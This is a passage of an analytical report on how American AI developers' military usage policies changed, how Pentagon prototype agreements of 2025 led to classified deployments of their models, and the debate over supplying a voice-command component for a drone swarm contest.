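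If that source was right, the earlier rules restricted research more than some operations, the reverse of a research carve-out. An approved agency could run Claude on real foreign intelligence, while a customer trying new uses in a test environment faced restrictions. This makes some sense, because Anthropic could judge a named use by a named agency, whereas an open-ended experiment might lead anywhere. But it is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that developers accept defence research more readily than defence operations.

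Court records later confirmed part of the plan. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Anthropic's lawsuit against the department over the company's exclusion from government work. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that, by January 2026, the companies whose platforms provided Claude to the department had accepted a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The policy permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

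This was broader than what Anthropic had said publicly. A month earlier, its help page had given foreign intelligence analysis as its example of an exception and listed malicious cyber operations and domestic surveillance among the remaining restrictions. Anthropic could argue that a lawful military operation is not "malicious", or that the page gave only an example. Both arguments are defensible, but a member of the public who read the page in December would not have guessed that Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in cyberattacks.

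The defence policy was also only a contractual limit. The District Court recorded that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the department used the model. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement in 2026, it used this weakness as a selling point, writing that other laboratories had "relied primarily on usage policies" as safeguards in national security work.

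The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) that took effect on 12 November bars everyone else from using Claude to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", or to write software for targeting, fire control or engagement. It also bars tracking people or their property without consent, and gives "battlefield management" as an example alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), described most of the changes as clarifications and said the company had drawn on misuse it had seen in weapons development and surveillance.

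Those clauses would prohibit the work of the Maven Smart System, yet Claude has run inside it. The separate defence terms must have allowed this. A graduate student with a small air force grant has no such terms, so asking Claude to help simulate a missile seeker breaks the policy, even though the student's work is years away from any mission. The clause that lets Anthropic "tailor use restrictions" applies to "certain governmental customers", which seems to exclude universities even when a government pays for their work.

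Anthropic states that its prohibitions do not rule out any industry or line of business outright, so a defence contractor, such as an arms manufacturer, may use Claude for its accounting.

### Google and Meta

Google's earliest known limit on military AI dates from its 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London laboratory. Time magazine reported in August 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. Neither side has published the wording. The report was prompted by a letter that nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed in May 2024, asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. DeepMind's leaders had little power to enforce the promise, particularly after Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

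On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles and deleted all four of its pledges, including those on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a company blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

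A company could accept all these reasons for working with democratic governments and still refuse to build weapons. The post did not explain why the 2018 limits had been wrong, or which projects they had blocked. Google replaced the limits with promises of human oversight, testing, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and said it would proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks. A weapons project, which the old text had ruled out, would now go through the same weighing of risks and benefits as a medical one.

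Meta releases its Llama models as free open-weight downloads, with an acceptable use policy that bans use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. In early November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorised. Days later, on 4 November, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir.

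Clegg argued that if American open models did not become the standard, Chinese ones might, and Google made a similar argument three months later. He cited Oracle, which was using Llama to help aircraft technicians with maintenance documents, and Scale AI, which was adapting it for missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta's exemption thus covered operational planning from its first public version, with no earlier research stage. The ban on military use stayed in the public licence, so only armies covered by the exemption may use the models. In 2025 Meta extended the exemption to several US allies in Europe and Asia.

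Microsoft had less to change in its military rules. In October 2018, while Google was withdrawing from Project Maven, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep supplying the US military with its best technology. By 2024 it held several software contracts with the armed forces, as Bloomberg noted. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor while OpenAI's rules still forbade military use.

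### Shoker's charge of deliberate vagueness

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in June 2025. She often gave feedback on its military usage policies. In February 2026, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head, she argued in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the leading developers have no coherent policy on military use. She wrote that their rules "are vague and often change", which lets company leaders preserve "optionality", the freedom to decide later.

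Her main example was OpenAI, her former employer. It prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021, then replaced the ban in 2024 with language that gave few specifics. By 2026, when asked about a drone trial that involved its open models, it said the work must comply with its usage policy, which could be read to permit or forbid it. She also criticized Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the ground that current models are not reliable enough, and she inferred that the company's commitment against them could lapse once it decided that they were.

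Shoker wrote that she drew only on public reporting, so her post is an informed reading of the texts, not testimony about what OpenAI's managers intended. The texts support much of it. OpenAI's spokesperson declined in 2024 to say how much military work the ban on harm covered, and Anthropic's public page was narrower than its defence terms. But a developer that did not know what its models would be able to do in a year might also write loose rules and revise them often, and the wording alone does not show whether the reason was uncertainty or calculation.

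No company has answered her directly. OpenAI's defence of broad wording dates from 2024, when Felix told The Intercept that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was "broad yet easily grasped and relevant in numerous contexts". After criticism of OpenAI's Pentagon deal in 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised additions to the agreement that would make the company's principles "very clear" (The Intercept, 2026). In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) went further, saying that the company should be clear about how customers can and cannot use its technology and that the hardest questions belong to the democratic process.

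The July principles are much more specific than anything OpenAI had published before, but they are also more permissive than the 2023 text. Shoker had complained that the public could not tell what the rules allowed and that leaders could change them at will, and the principles help mainly with the first problem. OpenAI expects them to develop like common law, through decisions on particular cases, but it promises to share that precedent "with the company". Staff may learn how OpenAI decided a hard case, subject to secrecy rules, while the public will see a change to the principles only after the company has made it.

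### Whether the policies name research

These four companies' policies contain hardly any explicit exceptions for defence-funded research, although a common account holds that developers banned military use and exempted research. The closest is in Anthropic's rules on computer security, which allow research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. That would cover most of the DARPA contest, but it applies to any researcher, and it does not extend to the weapons section, which lists "design" and "test" among the forbidden activities. OpenAI states that customers may use its models for research, but it does so in a section about training rival models. Google's policy for users of its generative AI, as revised in December 2024, allows exceptions on scientific, educational and artistic grounds. Meta's ban has no research exception.

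Companies more often allow defence-funded research by implication than through an explicit exception. When OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its prohibited uses, it stopped forbidding defence-funded research, along with much else. The sample is small and entirely American, and unpublished contracts may well contain research terms. The published rules depend on what the system does and who the customer is. The table gives the latest terms for each company, with Anthropic's defence policy on its own row.

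| Rules | What they bar | What they allow | Who can grant exceptions | Do they name research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies, November 2026 | Weapons development, procurement or use; mass domestic surveillance; force without appropriate human judgement | National security work that OpenAI has approved, which may include targeting | OpenAI, for a particular partner and use | In general terms, but not defence research |
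| Anthropic public policy, November 2026 | Designing, testing or operating weapons; battlefield management; tracking people without consent | Other work by any industry, including defence | Anthropic, by contract with certain government customers | Security research only |
| Anthropic defence policy, January 2026 | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection | Anthropic, by negotiation | Not in the court's summary |
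| Google AI principles, February 2025 | No listed applications | Projects whose likely benefits, in Google's view, substantially outweigh the risks | Google, which can also rewrite the principles | No exception for defence research |
| Meta's Llama policy, with the exemptions of 2024 and 2025 | Military use, warfare and espionage, for everyone without an exemption | Defence and national security work by US agencies, their contractors and some allies | Meta | No |

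## How prototype agreements became classified deployments

Company policies left most details of military work to negotiated contracts. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed the same type of contract, agreeing to build prototypes for the Pentagon for up to $200 million. Eight months later, OpenAI's agreement covered the use of its models on classified networks, and by September 2026 military users of the Maven Smart System were working with ChatGPT and xAI's model, Grok.

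OpenAI's deal is the best documented of the four. The department moved it from prototype to classified deployment by amending the agreement, without first declaring the prototype a success or signing a separate contract for a finished product.

### The 2025 awards

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award in its daily contract list on 16 June 2025. HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, reproduces the notice in its entry *HQ08832590012*. The Pentagon described the deal as a $200 million prototype other transaction agreement. OpenAI would develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose models, and "enterprise" is the Pentagon's term for its administrative side. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing, all of it from fiscal year 2025 funds for research,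 development, test and evaluation.

Judged by who paid for it, the agreement was research, although the customer named warfighting as one of its purposes on the first day. The initial sum was 1% of the agreement's ceiling. The notice did not include the budget activity, so outsiders could not tell whether the money came from an account for early prototypes or from the much larger one for upgrading systems already in service. DefenseScoop pointed out that the notice also did not specify the capabilities or the missions.

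In a statement that The Washington Times quoted, OpenAI instead emphasised that it would help the department prototype how frontier AI "can transform its administrative operations". Both descriptions can be accurate, but someone who had read only OpenAI's would probably have expected the work to be administrative.

Four weeks later the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to all four companies. CDAO (2025) gave each a ceiling of $200 million and described the goal as "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a multi-step task with some independence. The announcement did not use the word "prototype". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that all four deals were prototype agreements, whereas DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* called them indefinite-delivery contracts, a standard type under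 which the government orders as much as it needs. The notice for OpenAI and the contract papers released later support The Decoder's account.

CDAO also said it was already giving many of the latest generative models to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or in a field such as cyber operations. The commands had access through an Army service, and other staff could use models built into platforms such as the Maven Smart System. The military therefore had access to this kind of AI through other channels from the start of the prototype work.

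### What the companies agreed to do

For more than a year the public knew little beyond these announcements. Then Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They include the original agreements with all four companies and later amendments, with heavy redactions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted the documents on its website.

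The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". An information-sharing provision in all four agreements let the department share sensitive material with the companies, such as test datasets based on the military's own uses, plans for adopting AI, and briefings on "operational missions and threats". The briefings were meant to inform how the companies developed and released their technology.

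In return, the department got access to the companies' best language models and advice. The companies would comment on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and join its staff in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through. Google was also to run seminars on deploying AI responsibly and brief the department on how America's adversaries use AI.

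All this was supposed to lead to the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for real problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This refinement matters more than the briefings for deciding where a company's responsibility ends. A developer that sells a finished product under a usage policy can argue that the customer chose how to use it, but that argument is much weaker if the developer keeps adjusting the model to suit intelligence analysts.

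Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI and military conflict, told Biddle that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The wording Biddle quotes is better evidence of close collaboration than of those uses, because "autonomous systems" could mean a drone that picks its own targets or a supply truck that drives itself. Goodfriend's stronger point is that companies advertised firm limits on autonomous weapons after signing agreements that listed autonomous systems as an area of work. The limits and the agreements may be compatible, but the public could not check.

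The companies also agreed to forecast risks, including those that their own next models might pose. The contract drafters justified this by citing the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and the need to avoid strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who had criticised the company's 2024 policy change, saw a conflict of interest. She told Biddle that the forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and favoured risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. The department had a reason to ask the companies, because they know things about their unreleased models that nobody else can know. The terms that Biddle quotes allow the department to test the models itself as well, but don't require it to.

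### The amendments of February 2026

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, the items a contractor must hand over. The government redacted the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality.

OpenAI's amendments are the easiest to follow. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI and the department signed a document on 6 February 2026 accepting an expanded version numbered P00003. The Intercept received a text with that number, but both parties say it was a draft and that its wording on "minimal refusal rates" never took effect. One deliverable was headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models".

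On 27 February the two sides signed another version of the agreement, which permitted the use of OpenAI's services across the military's classified networks. It kept the earlier heading on testing and refining the models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. Research and operational use were by then parts of the same contract, and a company that wanted to accept only the research would have had to split the contract.

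Classified networks are the closed computer systems on which the department handles secret information. A model on an unclassified network can help with much military work, but staff cannot lawfully show it a secret intelligence report. Moving models to classified networks removes the main practical barrier to using them on missions, though it doesn't prove that anybody did so. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's purpose as supporting real operations on its intelligence and warfighting networks.

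The February amendment also provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, where they would help government employees set up and use the system. OpenAI had announced part of this in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, promising that engineers with security clearances would help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", and presenting their involvement as a protection. It may be one, because an engineer on site can notice misuse that nobody at OpenAI's offices would see, but the same engineer is also there to make the system more useful to the command. OpenAI's engineers could work at the headquarters running a campaign, whereas Google's staff had visited Beale Air Force Base in 2017 to meet the analysts who would test their software.

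The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the amendment. Biddle notes that the released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. Its absence may not mean much, because OpenAI's section first appears in the classified version of its agreement, and the government had not yet released the other two companies' agreements for classified networks.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the February deal "definitely rushed". Within days, Axios reported that OpenAI and the department had agreed to adjust it again after a public backlash over surveillance, but had not formally signed the new language. It was the third time in under a month that they had agreed to new terms.

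Google and xAI quickly reached follow-up agreements. Anthropic's refusal to sign one without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons began its public dispute with the department. Its model had already reached classified systems through platforms that other companies supplied, so operational use began before its own prototype agreement led to a follow-up.

On 1 May the department announced a larger group of classified-network agreements. Martin (2026), writing for DW, counted seven companies, while DefenseScoop (2026) counted eight and traced the effort to the previous summer's awards.

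### What the deployment looked like by September

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September 2026 that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, and had switched all the Maven Smart System and Palantir work "months ago". He said Maven's military users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than either. Michael was in a legal fight with Anthropic, so his comparison of the models deserves little weight, but he had no obvious reason to misstate which models Maven was running.

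Ordinary chat models had spread widely, but the agentic workflows that the four companies were originally supposed to develop were still unfinished, at least in some places. One official complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform for unclassified work, which had opened in December 2025. The official could not build agents there or connect it to an inbox, and said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. Other users may have had more access, since the platform's staff were teaching sailors to build agents in July.

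The money is harder to trace. Officials last changed OpenAI's entry in HigherGov on 31 March 2026, a month after the department opened its classified networks to the company's models. The deal was still classed as a prototype agreement, though its end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Its potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the department had committed about $2 million in total. The $200 million ceiling appears only in the notice reproduced in the entry.

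The database may have lagged behind the amendments, other accounts may have paid for the deployment, or OpenAI may have charged very little at first. The last explanation fits a report by the independent journalist Jack Poulson, *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, which identified a separate $3.5 million contract with the military's cyber operations command as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. That contract was active in March 2026, and readers had to log in to a government website to see the disclosure. Spending on this scale is a poor measure of how important a model has become to its users.

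### Production without a second competition

The usual route from prototype to production is a follow-on production award, which needs no new competition if the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded. The award can be a further "other transaction" agreement or a standard contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

Congress first let DARPA use other transactions for research in 1989, on a temporary basis, and later extended the authority to the whole Defense Department and to prototypes and production. Poulson notes in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that two founders of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology firms, credit Lauren Dailey in their memoir with devising the mechanism for production.

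OpenAI's entry lists its award as made under full and open competition, so the first condition appears to be met. The entry shows no production award. If the department judges the prototype a success, it could still give OpenAI a much larger contract without letting Google or anyone else bid.

Such contracts can be enormous. GAO cites an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft adapted for soldiers. The Army awarded a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion, then cut it back after hardware and software problems. It had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025. A smaller project, a system for background checks, also ran into trouble. The department signed the prototype agreement in 2018 and planned full deployment for 2019, but delays pushed the production award to 2021. So a product may still not work well after it has officially left the prototype stage.

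The department has less need of this step for a language model, because extra copies don't have to be manufactured. To give ChatGPT to another 10,000 people, the department needs computing power, security approval and the vendor's agreement, which the vendor can give by signing an amendment.

Staying in a prototype agreement may also suit a developer that worries about preserving its own limits on military use. The government can terminate a standard contract unilaterally, but the contractor generally cannot. Officials told GAO that some other transaction agreements let the contractor withdraw without the government's consent. A company with that clause could leave if it disliked the direction of the work, though it would lose its influence and the money.

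### What GAO found when it counted

GAO studied the department's use of other transactions, excluding research agreements, from fiscal year 2021 through 2024. It analysed federal procurement data, compared them with the department's reports to Congress, and interviewed contracting officials. The department committed $62.9 billion through these transactions over the four years, and $56.3 billion of that, or 90%, went to prototype agreements.

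The department cannot say how many prototypes reached production. It tracks production awards made as other transactions, about $2 billion worth in fiscal year 2024. But a successful prototype can also move to a standard contract, which does not count as an other transaction, and the department does not track those contracts. The data therefore do not show that nine-tenths of the money bought things that never reached the troops.

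The department counted those standard contracts by hand for its fiscal year 2023 report to Congress and listed 48, but GAO found that only seven were correctly labelled. Most of the others were prototype or production agreements. Officials attributed the error to a field they had accidentally left out of their data request. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to set up proper tracking.

To see what happened to particular projects, GAO also examined 18 weapon development efforts that had used prototype agreements.

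| Planned route into service | Efforts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreements only | 2 | Satellites that successive generations will replace |
| Follow-on production without new competition | 2 | Control software for missile-warning satellites |
| Standard contracts, without the follow-on power | 10 | Army air-defence vehicles |
| Undecided, or cancelled | 4 | A longer-range self-propelled howitzer |

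GAO did not choose its sample at random and warned against generalising from it. The auditors started with their annual reviews of the department's costliest weapon programmes and selected three groups that had used these agreements often: Army air and missile defence, Army long-range artillery and missiles, and military satellites. Most of the 18 efforts are complicated hardware and none is a commercial language model, so the finding that ten planned to switch to standard contracts is almost no guide to what will happen to ChatGPT.

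In other parts of the audit, officials said the power to award follow-on production agreements suited small software projects better than big weapons, because complex hardware is rarely ready to manufacture when prototyping ends. The department had mostly used these agreements to buy software, IT systems and adapted commercial products, and a military chatbot roughly fits that description.

The two satellite efforts are probably the nearest match to OpenAI's deal. The Space Development Agency, which runs them, plans no separate production stage. Its satellites last about five years, and it intends to replace each generation under a new prototype agreement. It planned to have more than 100 in orbit by 2026. The satellites are supposed to provide communications and missile warning for real missions, so "prototype" describes the contract rather than the condition of the equipment. AI vendors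 also replace their models regularly, but much faster. In an earlier report, GAO criticised the agency's approach to development, warning that it could keep investing in new generations without having delivered what it promised, but did not object to the type of agreement.

Fielding a prototype isn't unusual for the Army either. Commanders had urgently asked for air-defence vehicles, and the Army awarded prototype agreements for them in 2018 and 2019, fielded the first in 2021, and only later bought the rest with a standard contract.

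The department's use of these agreements is likely to keep growing. Spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, made them the default for projects on the department's software acquisition route, and an executive order the next month directed the department to prefer them generally. A bill in Congress, the FoRGED Act, proposed letting the department make some production awards without a prior prototype agreement. Contracting officials told GAO that this might attract more companies but would remove the phase in which the department finds out whether the technology meets its needs.

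### Whether "prototype" hides deployment

Prototype agreements can save time. One official told GAO that getting a proposal after requesting one takes three to six months under standard rules, compared with one or two months for an other transaction. Army officials said that internal reviews were at least two months shorter. CDAO made the same case for the AI awards in 2025, saying that they showed defence acquisition could "move at the speed of emerging technology". But according to the department's own guide, it is a myth that these agreements are always faster, since the parties have to negotiate all the terms. Award times for the efforts that GAO examined ranged from about one month to 16 months.

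The agreements also let the department try something before buying it in quantity. For example, the Army found that the howitzer's new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing, and it cancelled the project in 2023 instead of ordering the guns. With AI, the department could try four suppliers at once for a small first payment. Michael thinks relying on one company's model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company may change every month. He has a point, and having several other developers under agreement must have made it easier to replace Anthropic's model within months.

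Trying a model before buying it is a safeguard only if the trial comes before the military uses the model. In the summer of 2025 DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done to establish that the four companies' models could be trusted with military work. An official replied that the department would assess the models' opportunities and risks as part of its prototyping effort, and declined to give details.

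Jack Shanahan, the former director of Project Maven, told the site he favoured letting people experiment. Using the models operationally was different, he said, and needed confidence based on both the companies' tests and the government's own. Khlaaf accepted that some experiments and research projects can do without formal testing, but argued that work on "critical national security challenges" could not. She said such testing usually takes much longer than the department had taken to put the four deals together. She also rejected the idea that experiments are harmless. If the military trains a model further on sensitive data, for example, someone may later be able to extract that data from its answers.

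The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the size of the office that oversees operational testing in half, according to Khlaaf.

The charge that the department hid its intentions is only partly fair. It had listed warfighting in the first public notice, and the legal definition of a prototype allows for a demonstration of operational utility. But the prototype label let officials answer questions about safety as if the models were still on trial. Nobody outside the department can name the date when the trial ended, because the law didn't require one. A follow-on production award would have required a judgement that the prototype had succeeded, but the department could widen the use of OpenAI's models by amendment without that finding. It may have tested the models thoroughly anyway, under the headings that it redacted.

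Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, argued in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that the department and technology companies increasingly use their contracts to set rules for military AI that lawmakers or regulators might otherwise have set. She doubts that this "regulation by contract" suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the case of the 2025 agreements, the public first saw the terms 14 months after the companies signed, in redacted form, because a news outlet had gone to court.

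## Supplying one part of a weapon system

The prototype agreements of 2025 named broad areas of work but did not specify what a company's model would do inside any particular weapon. A Pentagon contest that opened in January 2026 sought software for commanding drone swarms by voice. In one of the bids the Pentagon selected, OpenAI's technology would be used only to translate a commander's words into digital instructions.

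Such a limit depends on what might be called the component argument. It holds that a developer whose rules forbid building weapons has not built one if its model does a single task, harmless in itself, inside a larger system, whatever the rest of that system does. The conclusion depends on what counts as "the system", because a rule about what a system does applies differently to the model alone than to the model with armed drones attached.

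### The drone swarm challenge

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a contest on 13 January with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new part of US Special Operations Command. The contest offered up to $100 million in awards for an "orchestrator", software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

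The military wanted the software because most drones need at least one trained operator each. The warfare group had taken over from Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), the larger problem was making drones useful to commanders who could not spare troops to fly them one at a time. Entrants had to supply only software, which had to fit existing vehicles with little modification.

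The contest was for research and development intended to reach the field quickly. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* describes five phases over six months, starting with software and moving to tests with real vehicles. Later phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which probably means everything up to the strike. Under Secretary Emil Michael promised that companies able to perform would go straight into follow-on contracts so that the military could field their software at scale.

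The six months have passed without a published result. On 19 November the department said that the programme had advanced and that it would release the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

### From spoken order to drone action

OpenAI's role became public on 13 February, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that the company had partnered with two defence technology companies in the contest. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's technology would translate voice commands and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. The bid led by Applied Intuition, a contractor that makes autonomous vehicles, limited OpenAI to the "mission control" element, according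 to Bloomberg, which reviewed the document.

The table breaks the process into steps.

| Step | What happens | OpenAI's reported role |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A commander speaks, types or uses touch controls | None |
| Translation | Software turns the order into instructions that machines can process | This step |
| Planning | Software divides the task among vehicles and revises the plan as information arrives | None, if planning counts as operating the swarm |
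| Movement | Each vehicle steers and keeps its place in the group | None |
| Targets | Vehicles detect possible targets and share what they find | None |
| Attack | A vehicle strikes | None |

The boundary between translating commands and planning is the hardest to maintain. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample commands from the guidance for bidders. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" needs little interpretation, because it names five vehicles and a standard formation. Another sample tells the vehicles to hold position and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry out that command, the software needs the line's location, a definition of a threat and a response for the vehicles if one appears.

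A strict translator would leave those gaps for the commander or the planning software to fill, but a large language model can easily fill them itself, and when it does, it is planning. The contest's sponsors wanted something close to this. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the contest opened, asked for plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which requires much more than transcribing a commander's words.

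OpenAI had a limited role in the bids that named it. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that two existing partners had included the company's open-source technology in their submissions. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that OpenAI had not submitted its own bid, would help with installation, and had not yet finalised its agreements with the two companies. OpenAI also said it would ensure that any use of its tools followed its usage policy, which is difficult when partners can download the model and run it on their own computers.

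### Google withdraws and Anthropic loses

Google bid and was selected, but told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. The public learned of this only in late April, from Bloomberg reporting carried in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed mentioned an internal ethics review before the decision. They also showed that several Google employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed.

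A spokesperson for Google's public sector business said the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review. The records show that the review came before the withdrawal, but not that it caused it. Google could have both lacked staff for the project and disliked it. If ethics was the reason, the reviewers would have been applying something other than a published ban, because Google had deleted its written pledge against weapons a year earlier.

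In April Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* interprets the two decisions as a line between selling access to a general model and building a specific weapons application. Google's spokesperson similarly distinguished giving the Pentagon access to its models from developing custom ones for it. This is a version of the component argument in which the developer supplies the whole model and the customer chooses the task. It keeps Google's engineers from working on drone swarms, but a military programmer could still try to use Gemini to build a voice translator for a swarm.

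Anthropic applied to the contest, but the Pentagon rejected its bid for reasons that Bloomberg could not identify. The proposal, described in ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), went beyond OpenAI's role. Claude would have coordinated the fleet as well as translating the commander's intent, but it would not have chosen targets or made decisions about weapons. At the time, Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons. It concluded that the bid did not cross that line because a human could monitor the system and stop it. The company also proposed a joint research programme on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely.

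That reasoning depends on a working link between the human and the drones. Under the guidance for bidders, however, the orchestrator had to work with intermittent communications and might eventually have to run without cloud access. The guidance did require the software to accurately show operators how much contact they had, "preventing false assumptions of control". A commander might also set limits before the link failed. But a human who can stop the swarm only while the radio works has less control than Anthropic's description suggests.

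According to people familiar with the matter, SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI planned to work on the entire project together. They did not argue that they were supplying only one component. Elon Musk, who runs both, had previously argued for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack their own targets. The Pentagon also picked Palantir. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) named xAI as the only leading AI developer to have bid, apart from OpenAI's limited role, but later reporting showed that Google and Anthropic had both submitted proposals in January.

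### Whether a part can be judged alone

Most parts of most weapons also have civilian uses. A drone's batteries, radio and processor would work equally well in a delivery van, and few people think the battery maker is in the arms trade. Similarly, a model that turns speech into structured instructions for a weapon system could do the same in a warehouse. If supplying any useful part counted as making weapons, the category would cover a large share of industry and be too broad to serve as a limit.

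Responsibility could also reasonably fall on whoever designs the whole system. Applied Intuition would choose the parts, see the military's requirements and test how the parts behave together. OpenAI could not judge from its own model whether a drone would hold fire after losing contact. Making one company responsible for the whole may be safer than dividing responsibility among a dozen suppliers.

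Limiting the model to translation can also reduce risk. Manson reports that even some defence officials were alarmed at the idea of putting chatbots into weapons platforms, and said it would be important to restrict generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. Language models sometimes make errors confidently, and a translation error is easier to catch than an error in flight if the software reads the order back before acting on it.

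The purpose of this part is a problem for the component argument. Michael Dodd, then acting deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said at the launch that the contest would deliver "a human-machine interaction layer that will directly impact the lethality" of the drones. OpenAI's technology would be part of that layer. The Pentagon already had drones and was paying for a faster way to command many of them. A battery maker may not know where its batteries go, but OpenAI knew about the bids, and the contest's purpose was public.

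Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised a second objection. She wrote that whether OpenAI's role fits its usage policy depends on whether one can treat a model in isolation from the weapon system around it. She thought that companies which call their tools "non-offensive", as Google did over Project Maven, may misunderstand how humans and machines share authority in war. No single component decides to kill, and the trigger, she noted, involves the least AI. A person gives an order, software interprets it, other software makes a plan, sensors detect what is there, and each step narrows what can happen next.

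A Pentagon experiment from the same month illustrates her point. On 8 January a leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated them, told Breaking Defense that one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. In such a system, the operator's order contains the targeting decision. Software that translates a spoken order for the drones doesn't choose the targets, but a mistake in it can send the drones to the wrong vehicle. US policy calls for human judgement over the use of force, and the drones receive that judgement through the translator.

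The component argument accurately describes a narrow technical role, and in this case the role had a real safety benefit. But it does not show that the supplier has no part in building weapons. OpenAI's policy at the time barred weapons "development", and helping to install the command software for an attack swarm is taking part in development in any ordinary sense of the word.

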